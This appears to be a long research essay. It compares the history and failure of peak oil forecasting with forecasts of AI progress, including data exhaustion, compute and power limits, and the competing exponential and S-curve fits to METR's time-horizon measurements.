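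Mearns kept part of his case, pointing out that conventional crude was still on its plateau despite record prices. He also made a new forecast that oil would cost between $100 and $150 a barrel, perhaps for decades. James Hamilton, the economist who linked the 2008 oil shock to the recession, called this plausible in Econbrowser's *The peak in world oil production is yet to come*, but warned that a serious downturn in China would bring the price down. Oil was far below that range by early 2016.

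### The Oil Drum closes

The Oil Drum was the peak oil movement's main online meeting place. Kyle Saunders and Dave Summers, two American academics, founded it in 2005, and by the time it closed it had run more than 7,500 articles and 960,000 comments, according to *The Last Post of The Oil Drum* (2013). It was busiest during the Deepwater Horizon blowout and the Fukushima meltdowns, with more than 75,000 visitors a day.

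The editor Rembrandt Koppelaar announced The Oil Drum's closure in July 2013, in *An End to Eight Years of The Oil Drum* (Rembrandt, 2013). He blamed the cost of running the site and a shortage of new articles as contributors left. The Fabius Maximus list gives his forecast for the peak as 2012.

Some commentators took The Oil Drum's closure as proof that fracking had discredited the idea of peak oil. A former contributor disagreed in Peak Energy's *A Farewell To The Oil Drum* (2013). This writer had stopped contributing after changing jobs, moving house twice, getting divorced, having children and losing interest in the subject after more than five years. Those are believable reasons for a volunteer project to end. But rising oil output could also have made the subject less interesting, and the board's notice and one contributor's story aren't enough to establish how much that mattered.

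Readers responded to the announcement with offers of money and help. One reader had moved to a community without fossil fuels because of the site, and another, an engineer, had learned enough from it to get a job producing oil and gas.

### Those who kept defending the forecast

Bardi's retrospective, *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (2018), admits that the forecasters missed the date of the world peak and misjudged the role of unconventional oil. Bardi still concludes that there were never "compelling reasons based on historical data" to dismiss the idea, which he calls a valuable warning. He thinks people rejected it because it clashed with the belief that growth can continue and because it was a minority opinion.

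The world forecast was mainly about the date and the supply of other oil, so anyone who dismissed it for getting them wrong had a good reason, though he may be right about why many people disliked the idea. When he published Campbell's letter, Bardi also wrote that the real peak now seemed close and would probably go unrecognised when it arrived, which meant that a lack of recognition could never count as evidence against his claim.

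Bardi did criticise his own side. He wrote that nothing in the model supported treating the peak as an apocalypse, and that the movement had mostly failed to produce a political proposal.

Heinberg expected a peak in 2007 or 2008. In his 2025 article for young readers, he still says that production usually peaks when about half of the oil is gone, although Sorrell and colleagues found that most regions peaked well before that. Other defenders of peak oil now emphasise how little oil companies are discovering. Roger Blanchard writes in Resilience's *There's more to the oil story* (2026) that companies found about 4.25 billion barrels of crude in 2025, while the world used about 30 billion. The gap is real, but the comparison leaves out upward revisions to known fields, which supplied most of the growth in American reserves even before shale.

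### Who the believers were

Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, then a doctoral student in American studies, surveyed the movement's followers in 2011, recruiting them through the popular blogs of the writer James Howard Kunstler and the psychologist Kathy McMahon. He also conducted interviews and attended ASPO's 2009 conference in Denver. In *National Decline as the End of the World* (2013), he estimated that more than 200,000 Americans had come to believe that scarce resources would soon bring down industrial society.

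The respondents were mostly educated, middle-aged and politically liberal. Between 75 and 80% were men and about 90% were white. A review of his later book, Resilience's *Peak Oil* (2017), gives figures for how they prepared:

| Change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Stockpiled goods | Nearly 75% |
| Drove less | 53% |
| Bought a more fuel-efficient car | 32% |
| Changed occupation | 20% |
| Did nothing | 11% |

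Despite their liberal politics, most members of the peak oil movement prepared as individuals and had little faith in activism. Schneider-Mayerson connects this to a broader libertarian turn in American life and to the fact that members met mostly online. His *Disaster Movies and the 'Peak Oil' Movement* (2013) argues that apocalyptic films also influenced them, but the evidence for this is weak. According to the review, 78% of his respondents had seen *Independence Day*, but so had many Americans who never worried about oil. Some respondents did say that such films had shaped how they imagined the future.

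The sample probably overstates how much the average believer changed. Readers of Kunstler, who wrote about the collapse of industrial society, were likely more alarmed than most believers, and those who completed a long survey were likely even more committed. People also drove less for other reasons, including expensive petrol and the recession. The survey dates from 2011, before most of the shale boom, so it shows how far believers had committed themselves to the forecast rather than how they coped when it failed.

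### Two theories of failed prophecy

The most famous theory of how believers cope with failed predictions comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The book reports that members who had avoided publicity then sought converts. It concludes that committed believers who support one another will often respond to a failed prediction by believing more strongly and recruiting.

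Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly opened archives to argue that this account is false and that the authors knew it. The group had recruited before the flood date through magazine articles, press releases and visits from teenagers. Afterwards, Martin recanted and the group dissolved. Riecken had become a spiritual authority in the group, known as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, Martin wrote the message explaining it away only after Riecken had voiced doubts and then announced that a follower had cured them.

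Kelly also cites studies of Pentecostal, Baha'i and Jehovah's Witness groups in which failed predictions weakened belief or recruitment. Some scholars have reservations about his critique. One, in AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'*, objects that he is too dismissive of the members who kept believing in UFOs.

The peak oil movement looks more like Kelly's version. Its main site ran out of contributors, and prominent members such as Mearns changed their minds. Festinger's theory seems to fit Bardi and Heinberg better, but they are also the easiest to find, because people who lose interest stop writing. Kelly similarly points out that researchers mostly study the cults that survive. Peak oil also had no single night of failure. From 2005 to 2013, output grew slowly and prices were high, so believers had real evidence for their view.

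*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is a better guide to the arguments of those who stayed. Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts and recorded how they explained their mistakes. Several of their defences also appear in the peak oil debate.

| Tetlock's defence | Peak oil version |
|---|---|
| Right but early | Shale only delayed the peak by a few years (Bardi) |
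| The conditions did not apply | The forecast was about conventional oil (Campbell) |
| It was the right mistake to make | The forecast was a valuable warning (Bardi) |
| The subject is too unpredictable | Reserve figures and definitions are too poor (Campbell) |

Any of these defenses can be true. Tetlock saw bias in them because experts used them much more after failures than after successes. For instance, peak oil forecasters rarely said that Hubbert's 1970 date for the US peak had been lucky, although his best estimate was 1965. Whether a false alarm was the right mistake also depends on how much harm it did, and a fifth of Schneider-Mayerson's survey respondents had changed occupation.

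### The critics' own errors

Critics of peak oil also made large errors, and they were quicker to explain the other side's errors than their own. In July 2005 Daniel Yergin wrote that world oil production capacity could grow from 85 to 101 million barrels a day by 2010. Hamilton checked this in Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil* (2013) and found that output was only 89 million barrels a day at the end of 2012. Comparing capacity with output is a little unfair to Yergin because some capacity is always idle, but idle capacity could not account for most of the gap.

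Hamilton compared this with a forecast by T. Boone Pickens, a Texas oil investor, who had said in May 2005 that output could not rise above 84 million barrels a day. Pickens was wrong by about 5 million, less than half of Yergin's error, and he was right that oil would reach $60 that year. World output did reach Yergin's 101 million many years late, so his defenders could say, as peak oil forecasters did, that he was wrong only about the timing.

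Yergin went on to criticise the idea that the world was "running out of oil". Energy Bulletin, which sided with the peak oil forecasters, complained that few of them still believed this. The complaint is fair, because refuting a weaker claim did not explain why Yergin's own forecast had failed.

Michael Lynch's later look back at the debate concentrates on his opponents' mistakes. According to Lavery's summary in *A look back on 'peak oil' proves enlightening*, Lynch faults them for applying statistics badly to short runs of data and for believing that geology determines output. Both criticisms are sound, but Lynch had his own mistake to explain, a 2009 forecast that oil would return to about $30 a barrel.

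In one post, Fabius Maximus praised the IEA for predicting in 2008, almost correctly, how much liquid fuel the world would produce in 2015. But he called the result partly accidental, because the agency had not foreseen the recession, and noted that its price forecast was too high.

### Revision or rescue

A forecaster who changes a forecast may be learning from the evidence or protecting a belief from it. Four questions help to tell which:

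1. Did the forecaster say in advance what outcome would count as failure?
2. Did anyone compare the old forecast with what happened before a new one replaced it?
3. Did the model change as well as the date?
4. Could new evidence move the forecast in either direction?

Campbell's early forecasts committed him in advance by naming specific years, whereas "imminent" sets no deadline. His 2018 letter does not compare his old dates for peak world production with the outcome, but his followers checked some of his forecasts. The forum user smiley compared his 1999 country forecasts with production data for 2003, and Mother Jones reports that a contributor to The Oil Drum found his mid-1990s forecast of 2008 supply too low.

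Peak oil forecasters changed their dates more than their models. Campbell improved his model by giving each category of oil its own total and its own decline, but the OPEC figures he stressed could not explain why he had predicted the peak too early. Project Syndicate's *Has oil production peaked* complained that peak oil forecasters in general had not seriously tried to find out why they kept having to revise their dates.

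Campbell's dates for world production also moved only later. Some delay is consistent with honest forecasting. A forecaster who thinks the peak is equally likely in each year from 2005 to 2014 has an average date of 2009.5, and if 2005 passes without a peak, the average moves to 2010, half a year later. Campbell's date slipped somewhat faster than half a year per year, by at least ten years between 2004 and 2018. The slippage alone doesn't show that he did anything wrong, but together with the missing comparison and the vaguer date, it makes his 2018 position look more like an attempt to protect his forecast than an honest revision.

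Mearns did better. He started from the fact that output had kept rising, and he revised his account of supply to include new exploration, shale and better recovery from old fields. The evidence led him to expect more abundant oil overall, but he still worried about cost because output of conventional crude had stayed flat. He also forecast a price range that could prove too high or too low, and prices fell below it.

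## Which AI forecasts resemble peak oil forecasts?

AI forecasts most resemble peak oil forecasts when they predict that developers will run out of something they need, such as text, electricity, chips or money. Other forecasts predict that AI's abilities will level off, that a trend will reach some threshold by a certain date, or that progress will become very fast once AI can improve itself. Each kind could repeat a mistake made in oil forecasting, but some of those mistakes would make transformative AI seem further away than it is, and others would make it seem closer.

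### Four kinds of forecast

*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, forecasts the inputs to AI. It predicts that the computing power used for training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, at about the time natural text runs out. If training models to reason does not produce general new abilities, repeating the six years of scaling that followed ChatGPT could take 20 to 25 years. Many peak oil forecasters counted only the supply that companies already knew how to use, which left out shale. The same mistake in AI would lead forecasters to predict the slowdown too early and transformative AI too late.

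Forecasts of an AI plateau start from results instead of inputs. In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. (In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text.) *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* called this a big deal because Sutskever had been perhaps the most influential believer in scaling. Oil forecasters who fitted S-curves tended to place the turning point close to the present, whenever they made the forecast. Forecasters who fit S-curves to AI progress will also predict the slowdown too early.

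Forecasters who date an AI threshold by extending a trend resemble the optimists in the oil debate. Daniel Yergin, for example, correctly predicted continued growth, but his dates were many years too early. AI forecasts could likewise be too early if growth slows, or if the tasks measured are easier than real work. They could also be too late if growth speeds up. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. Going from tasks that take a working week to those that take a working year, roughly a fiftyfold increase, would take more than three years at the old rate and less than two at the new one.

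Predictions of rapid feedback date back to at least 1959, when the mathematician I.J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a study of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy). In 1962 Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. The closest match among oil forecasts is the prediction of collapse, which also depended on an event that has not happened. People who predicted collapse underestimated how well the world would adjust to scarce oil. A forecaster of rapid feedback could similarly predict too fast a takeoff by overlooking things that slow research down, such as experiments that take months.

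### Peak data

The AI forecast that most resembles peak oil forecasts is that developers will run out of human writing. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated how much text exists, projected how much developers would want, and looked for the year when demand would reach supply.

"Will We Run Out of Data?" projected demand for training text in two ways. One projection continued the past growth of training datasets, which had doubled about every 16 months. The other started from forecasts of available computing power and assumed that the best dataset size grows with the square root of computing power, so 100 times more computing calls for 10 times more text. For supply, the paper separated high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and filtered web pages, from everything else people write or say in digital form.

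| Text | Stock in 2022 (words) | Year used up, from past growth | Year used up, from computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality | 9 trillion | 2024 (2023–2025) | 2024 (2023–2025) |
| Low-quality | 740 trillion | 2032 (2028–2039) | 2040 (2034–2048) |

The brackets give 90% ranges. In the third column, a stock about 80 times larger lasts only eight years longer. Errors in the total therefore change the date as little as they changed Hubbert's, which is reassuring only if the forecaster has counted the right stock.

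"High-quality" text was a category much like conventional oil, because it meant the text that developers already knew how to use well. The paper acknowledged this problem, listing better filtering of low-quality text, more efficient use of data, and synthetic data (text that AI models generate) as reasons the forecast might fail.

In a 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues projected that models would use the whole supply of public human text between 2026 and 2032. They put the date a year or two earlier if developers "overtrain" models, meaning they train them on more text than is optimal for their size. The new date was sooner than the earlier estimates for the much larger stock of text, which had centred on 2032 and 2040. The 2022 abstract had warned of exhaustion before 2026, but only for high-quality text. The revision also found that including private text, such as social media posts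 and messages, would delay the limit by only about a year and a half.

Most peak oil forecasters inferred a shortage directly from a limited input, but the researchers expected developers to find other sources of data in time. The researchers named synthetic data and learning from other kinds of data as the most promising.

At the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024, Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that "we have but one internet" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He concluded that pretraining in its current form would end. His claim was narrower than the slogan "peak data" suggests. According to Low (2024), he thought existing data could still take AI further, and McKay reports in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* that he expected future systems to reason and act more independently.

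The slogan also leaves out an important difference between oil and text, which is that text can be reused. A car burns a litre of petrol once, but any number of models can learn from the same book, and one model can go through it several times. If developers run out of new text, their datasets therefore stop growing but don't shrink. Repetition does have limits, though. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) cites evidence that dozens of passes over a small, carefully filtered dataset work less well than training on a larger one of lower average quality.

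### What happened after 2024

AI progress sped up after Sutskever's talk, at first because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This lets developers improve a model without more human text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

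This looks a lot like shale making up for flat output from ordinary wells. But petrol from shale works in any car, while reinforcement learning may help more with some tasks than with others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, based on a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training had not focused on those conditions.

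Then pretraining itself began to improve faster. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or fragment of one), as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) puts GPT-4's loss at about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token. A later model reached about 0.76, or 47%, and began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

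Most of that improvement came late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

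*gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat stretch in this series came from trouble training larger models, although anyone who saw it at the end of 2025 could have concluded that pretraining had run out of data. Saudi Arabia's output in 2024 was likewise low for reasons unrelated to how much oil was left. If gw is right, the sudden improvement was also partly catching up, which makes it a poor guide to the future rate.

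The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, so the general improvement is not limited to OpenAI's test.

It is less clear how much synthetic data contributed. Patel and Han say that the leading developers use it widely, but they did not test whether it can expand a dataset without making models worse. They did test how much models had gained from better use of ordinary text. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the results on fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computing needed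 for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models.

Getting more out of existing text through better filtering resembles reserve growth in known oil fields. The effect may be weaker in the largest models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. If synthetic data turns out to be of limited use, better filtering cannot substitute for new text forever. The forecast that developers will use up public human text by 2032 could still be right, but the slowdown many people expected as a result has not happened so far.

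### Limits on power, chips and data

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* is a more thorough forecast about inputs. Computing used for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and the research group asked what might stop that growth. For each input, it estimated how much suppliers could provide by 2030, how much of it a single developer could get, and how large a training run this would allow. Besides power, chips and data, it considered latency, the unavoidable delay as signals pass through a model during training.

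| Input | Largest training run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Power | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's was likely to be possible, and that power would probably be the first limit. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model whose training required 27 megawatts. A 2030 run that stayed on trend would be 5,000 times larger. But chips would be about 4 times more efficient, simpler arithmetic would halve the power needed, and training would last 3 times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts that all US data centres used at the time.

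This method avoids several of the mistakes in the oil forecasts. It allows for new supply and more efficient use, and it accounts for the extra electricity a developer could get by paying for new power stations, given three to five years' notice. At fourfold growth a year, even its hundredfold range for power covers only a little over three years. The main question it leaves open is whether investors will provide the hundreds of billions of dollars that training on this scale would require.

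The supply of chips has kept growing so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, judged continued growth feasible and listed tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and changes in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might slow.

A limit on an input also matters less if developers need less of it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, whereas fourfold growth each year for three years would have meant 64 times as much. Some of these Claude models were among the most capable in the world. A forecaster could therefore have correctly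 predicted a severe shortage of computing power and still have been wrong about AI progress.

### Does the failure of peak oil count against alarm about AI?

Some people draw a much broader lesson from peak oil. Uprety, in *Peak Robot*, likens today's AI hype to "peak oil mania", and *Lessons From Peak Oil* turns the comparison into an argument:

1. Peak oil forecasters predicted disaster and were wrong.
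2. They were wrong because they underestimated innovation, treated reserves as fixed, ignored feedback from prices and underrated people's ability to adapt.
3. People who are alarmed about AI make the same mistakes.
4. Their alarm is therefore likely to be wrong too.

The first two steps are mostly right. The third is weak because people alarmed about AI believe both that very capable systems will arrive soon and that people will fail to control them. Someone who underestimates innovation will be too doubtful about the first belief. The comparison with peak oil is a stronger objection to the second, since researchers may find ways to make AI safe just as engineers found ways to extract shale oil. But rising oil prices made scarcity obvious and relieving it profitable, whereas a developer with a dangerous model may get no such warning and may earn more by releasing it early. *Lessons From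 Peak Oil* itself leaves open whether feedback always stabilises a system and whether people can adapt fast enough to AI.

The last step depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. False alarms are common among predictions that the world will run out of something, but the record of warnings about oil is mixed. Uprety argues that the fear of running out distracted people from the damage done by burning oil, which turned out to be the real problem.

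AI could also plausibly belong with growth trends that experts expected to slow, such as solar power. According to Epoch AI, installed solar capacity grew by about 50% a year between 2001 and 2010. The IEA's main scenarios repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off, but installations kept rising. A forecaster who places AI in this class will expect the sceptics to be wrong.

Muehlhauser found that the record of past AI forecasts, which might seem the obvious reference class, is less clear than its reputation suggests. Some early researchers, including Good, were far too optimistic, but others have a worse reputation than they deserve. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that needed flexibility. In a 1972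 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

The surviving forecasts are also a poor sample. About 70% of the 65 that Muehlhauser examined came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or a series of interviews that one person conducted in 2011–12. Most researchers published no date, and those who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it. The record of peak oil has a similar bias, since people remember Hubbert's success and forget the earlier American forecasts that failed.

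There is no neutral rule for choosing which past forecasts to compare with AI forecasts, so the choice can determine the conclusion before anyone looks at AI. A comparison is more useful when it identifies a cause of error. Peak oil forecasters left new sources of oil out of their totals, so we can check whether a given AI forecast leaves out new sources of progress. We learn very little from whether both groups sounded alarmed.

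### Where the comparison breaks down

Oil is finite, but AI capability has no known stock that developers use up. A power station that supplies one training run can supply the next, and the chips last for several years. Even if their electricity supply stopped growing, developers could still train new models every year with better methods, and the old models would keep working. AI progress may well have a ceiling, but reaching it would not cause the decline that made peak oil frightening. The ceiling is also harder to estimate without a known stock to measure, whereas Hubbert had geologists' figures for how much oil there might be.

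AI may also help to produce better AI by doing some of the research, whereas oil could only pay for research into drilling. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like ones an automated researcher could find by trial and error. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a great many advances in pretraining as early as 2027. Extracting a barrel of oil makes the next one harder to extract, on average, while each better model could make the next one easier to build. However, improvements may become harder to find, and nobody has established which effect will be stronger.

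Finally, continued growth in AI supports a forecast that it will reach some threshold, whereas continued growth in oil output counts against a forecast that the peak has arrived. A new record in oil output also overturns an apparent peak, but an AI system that has once done something will not usually lose the ability.

The hard part of forecasting a threshold is knowing where it lies. Peak oil forecasters didn't have this problem, because the peak is by definition the highest point on a graph of output. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. But as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of the published curve, nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Forecasters could correctly predict when the loss will reach 0.70 and still not know what a model at that level will be able to do.

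## How have curves fitted to AI progress fared?

Most forecasts that extend a curve of AI progress have so far been too slow. In February 2026 three researchers published an S-curve whose ceiling AI models had already passed. The exponential trend it challenged has been more accurate, but models have improved faster than that too. An older and more elaborate forecast estimated how much computation transformative AI would need and gave a median date in the 2050s, later than most forecasters now expect.

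### How METR estimates a time horizon

To time its tasks, METR pays specialists in programming, machine learning and security to do each one as fast as they can, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI model then attempts each task, typically six times, and a program checks the results. For each model, METR fits the curve

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

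where t is the length of a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, h is the time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. This is a logistic curve, but it describes how one model copes with tasks of different lengths, not how models improve over the years.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its time horizon for 80% reliability was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that tracks METR's results. The people METR times start with little background, so a two-hour task is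 one that would take two hours for a new hire rather than for someone who already knows the project.

METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizons. In March 2025 the line showed a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with an r² of 0.98. METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential trend reflects the models rather than the estimation method. METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

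### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Early S-curve fits to epidemics and other growth processes also tend to place the inflection point close to the date of the fit.

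Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. (METR has also published a higher figure for o3.) The curve must therefore have been near 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling was about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes. This estimate is rough, but the curve's typical error was only about five minutes, so the fit's actual ceiling is unlikely to be very different.

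| Model | METR's estimate | Date METR added it | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | December 2025 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | February 2026 | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | May 2026 | At least 4.8 |

METR had published the first of these estimates seven weeks before the date on the paper. The estimates are imprecise, but not by enough to put the true values below the ceiling. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the bottom of that range is well above 3 hours 20 minutes.

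The logistic curve had fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, so a 10% miss on a model with a two-hour horizon counted for far more than a 10% miss on one with a two-minute horizon. They fitted their curve to minimise these errors, while METR fitted its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where both misses count equally. The logistic also has an extra constant to adjust. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for these reasons. Cavallo's oil curves had fitted about equally well whatever their ceilings, whereas here the curve with the closer fit made the worse forecast.

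METR had also fitted a logistic curve, in 2025, and got an inflection point many years in the future. The other fit used the same equation and largely overlapping data, but put the inflection point eight months in the past. METR distrusts such fits because small differences in the data can produce very different answers. Early oil data could not determine a ceiling for the same reason.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, which treats the time horizon as a product of two abilities:

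h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term covers what a model can do without being trained to reason at length, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Each term follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

Laherrère had added S-curves together to describe successive waves of oil. When S-curves are multiplied instead, each new one scales up everything before it. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves that turn at staggered times can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one turns, then level off. If AI progress works this way, a long exponential record shows only that breakthroughs have arrived often enough so far. Predicting whether it will continue requires judging whether another breakthrough as large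 as reasoning is coming, and the curve contains no information about that.

This second model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so it needs a separate test. Its reasoning term could at most double after its inflection point, and its base term was already levelling off, so the horizon could not much more than double after June 2026. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon gives about seven hours by then, which suggests a ceiling of very roughly 14 hours. Mythos Preview had probably passed that ceiling before the predicted slowdown.

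Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to expose the fragility of exponential forecasts rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They showed that 15 data points were too few to determine the shape of the curve. But they also concluded that growth was "plateauing or possibly linear", which METR's later measurements contradict.

### Why the exponential is not a law

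METR's straight line predicted the direction of progress correctly but not its speed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) compares doubling times for different periods. The last row adds METR's more recent estimate.

| Period | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Long-run average | About 210 days |
| 2024 | About 185 days |
| 2025, up to August | About 135 days |
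| Recent models, as of 2026 | About 105 days |

Cotra calculated that, at the long-run rate, the best model would have a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May. The best public models can now finish week-long tasks, and a working month is two doublings away. Even at the long-run rate, models would reach that length in early 2028, about two years before METR's five-year window ends.

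A forecaster can always refit the exponential with a shorter doubling time, much as peak oil forecasters refitted their curves with a later peak, but the new rate may not last either. Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, and that growth in its own index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, sped up by 90% in April 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. If one new technique caused the acceleration, progress could slow again once developers have got most of the gains from it, as the second model of Ge and colleagues implies.

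A better way to choose between curves is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest, and see which one best predicts the hidden part. Epoch AI used this test to detect faster progress on three of its four measures of capability. The test helps rule out curves that fit the known data but predict poorly, though it cannot account for a change that begins after the data end, which is why the curves fitted to American oil production failed when shale arrived.

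METR's measurements are also least certain for the newest models. It warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its 2026 set of 228 tasks, because the set has too few long ones. METR (2026) reports that only 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings. At the recent pace, that is about a year of progress, so progress could have slowed or sped up further without the latest points showing it.

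METR has since responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reports. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

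An error of that size would change the date at which a model reaches any given horizon by about four months at the recent pace, or eight at the old one, which is small compared with most disagreements about timelines. But ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might also affect the rate. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the trend would look slower than it was.

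Drew Nguyen and William Fithian raise a more basic problem, which is whether human time measures difficulty for an AI at all evenly. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, using the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − βf(log t)

where α is a model's ability and f is a flexible curve that can rise steeply, gently or hardly at all. METR's version is the special case in which f is a straight line. They fitted the equation to four fifths of the task families at a time and tested it on the remaining fifth. It predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

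The fitted f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so the horizons of models of about GPT-4's generation could rise through that range with little real improvement. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Part of the apparent progress from 4 minutes to 15 therefore came from which tasks METR happened to have collected.

The overall trend holds up well despite this criticism. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially. When they plotted their ability scores instead of horizons and rescaled them to match METR's chart, the two series were almost identical, with an r² of 0.996. A model's ability score depends on its results across every task, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. The steady line on METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

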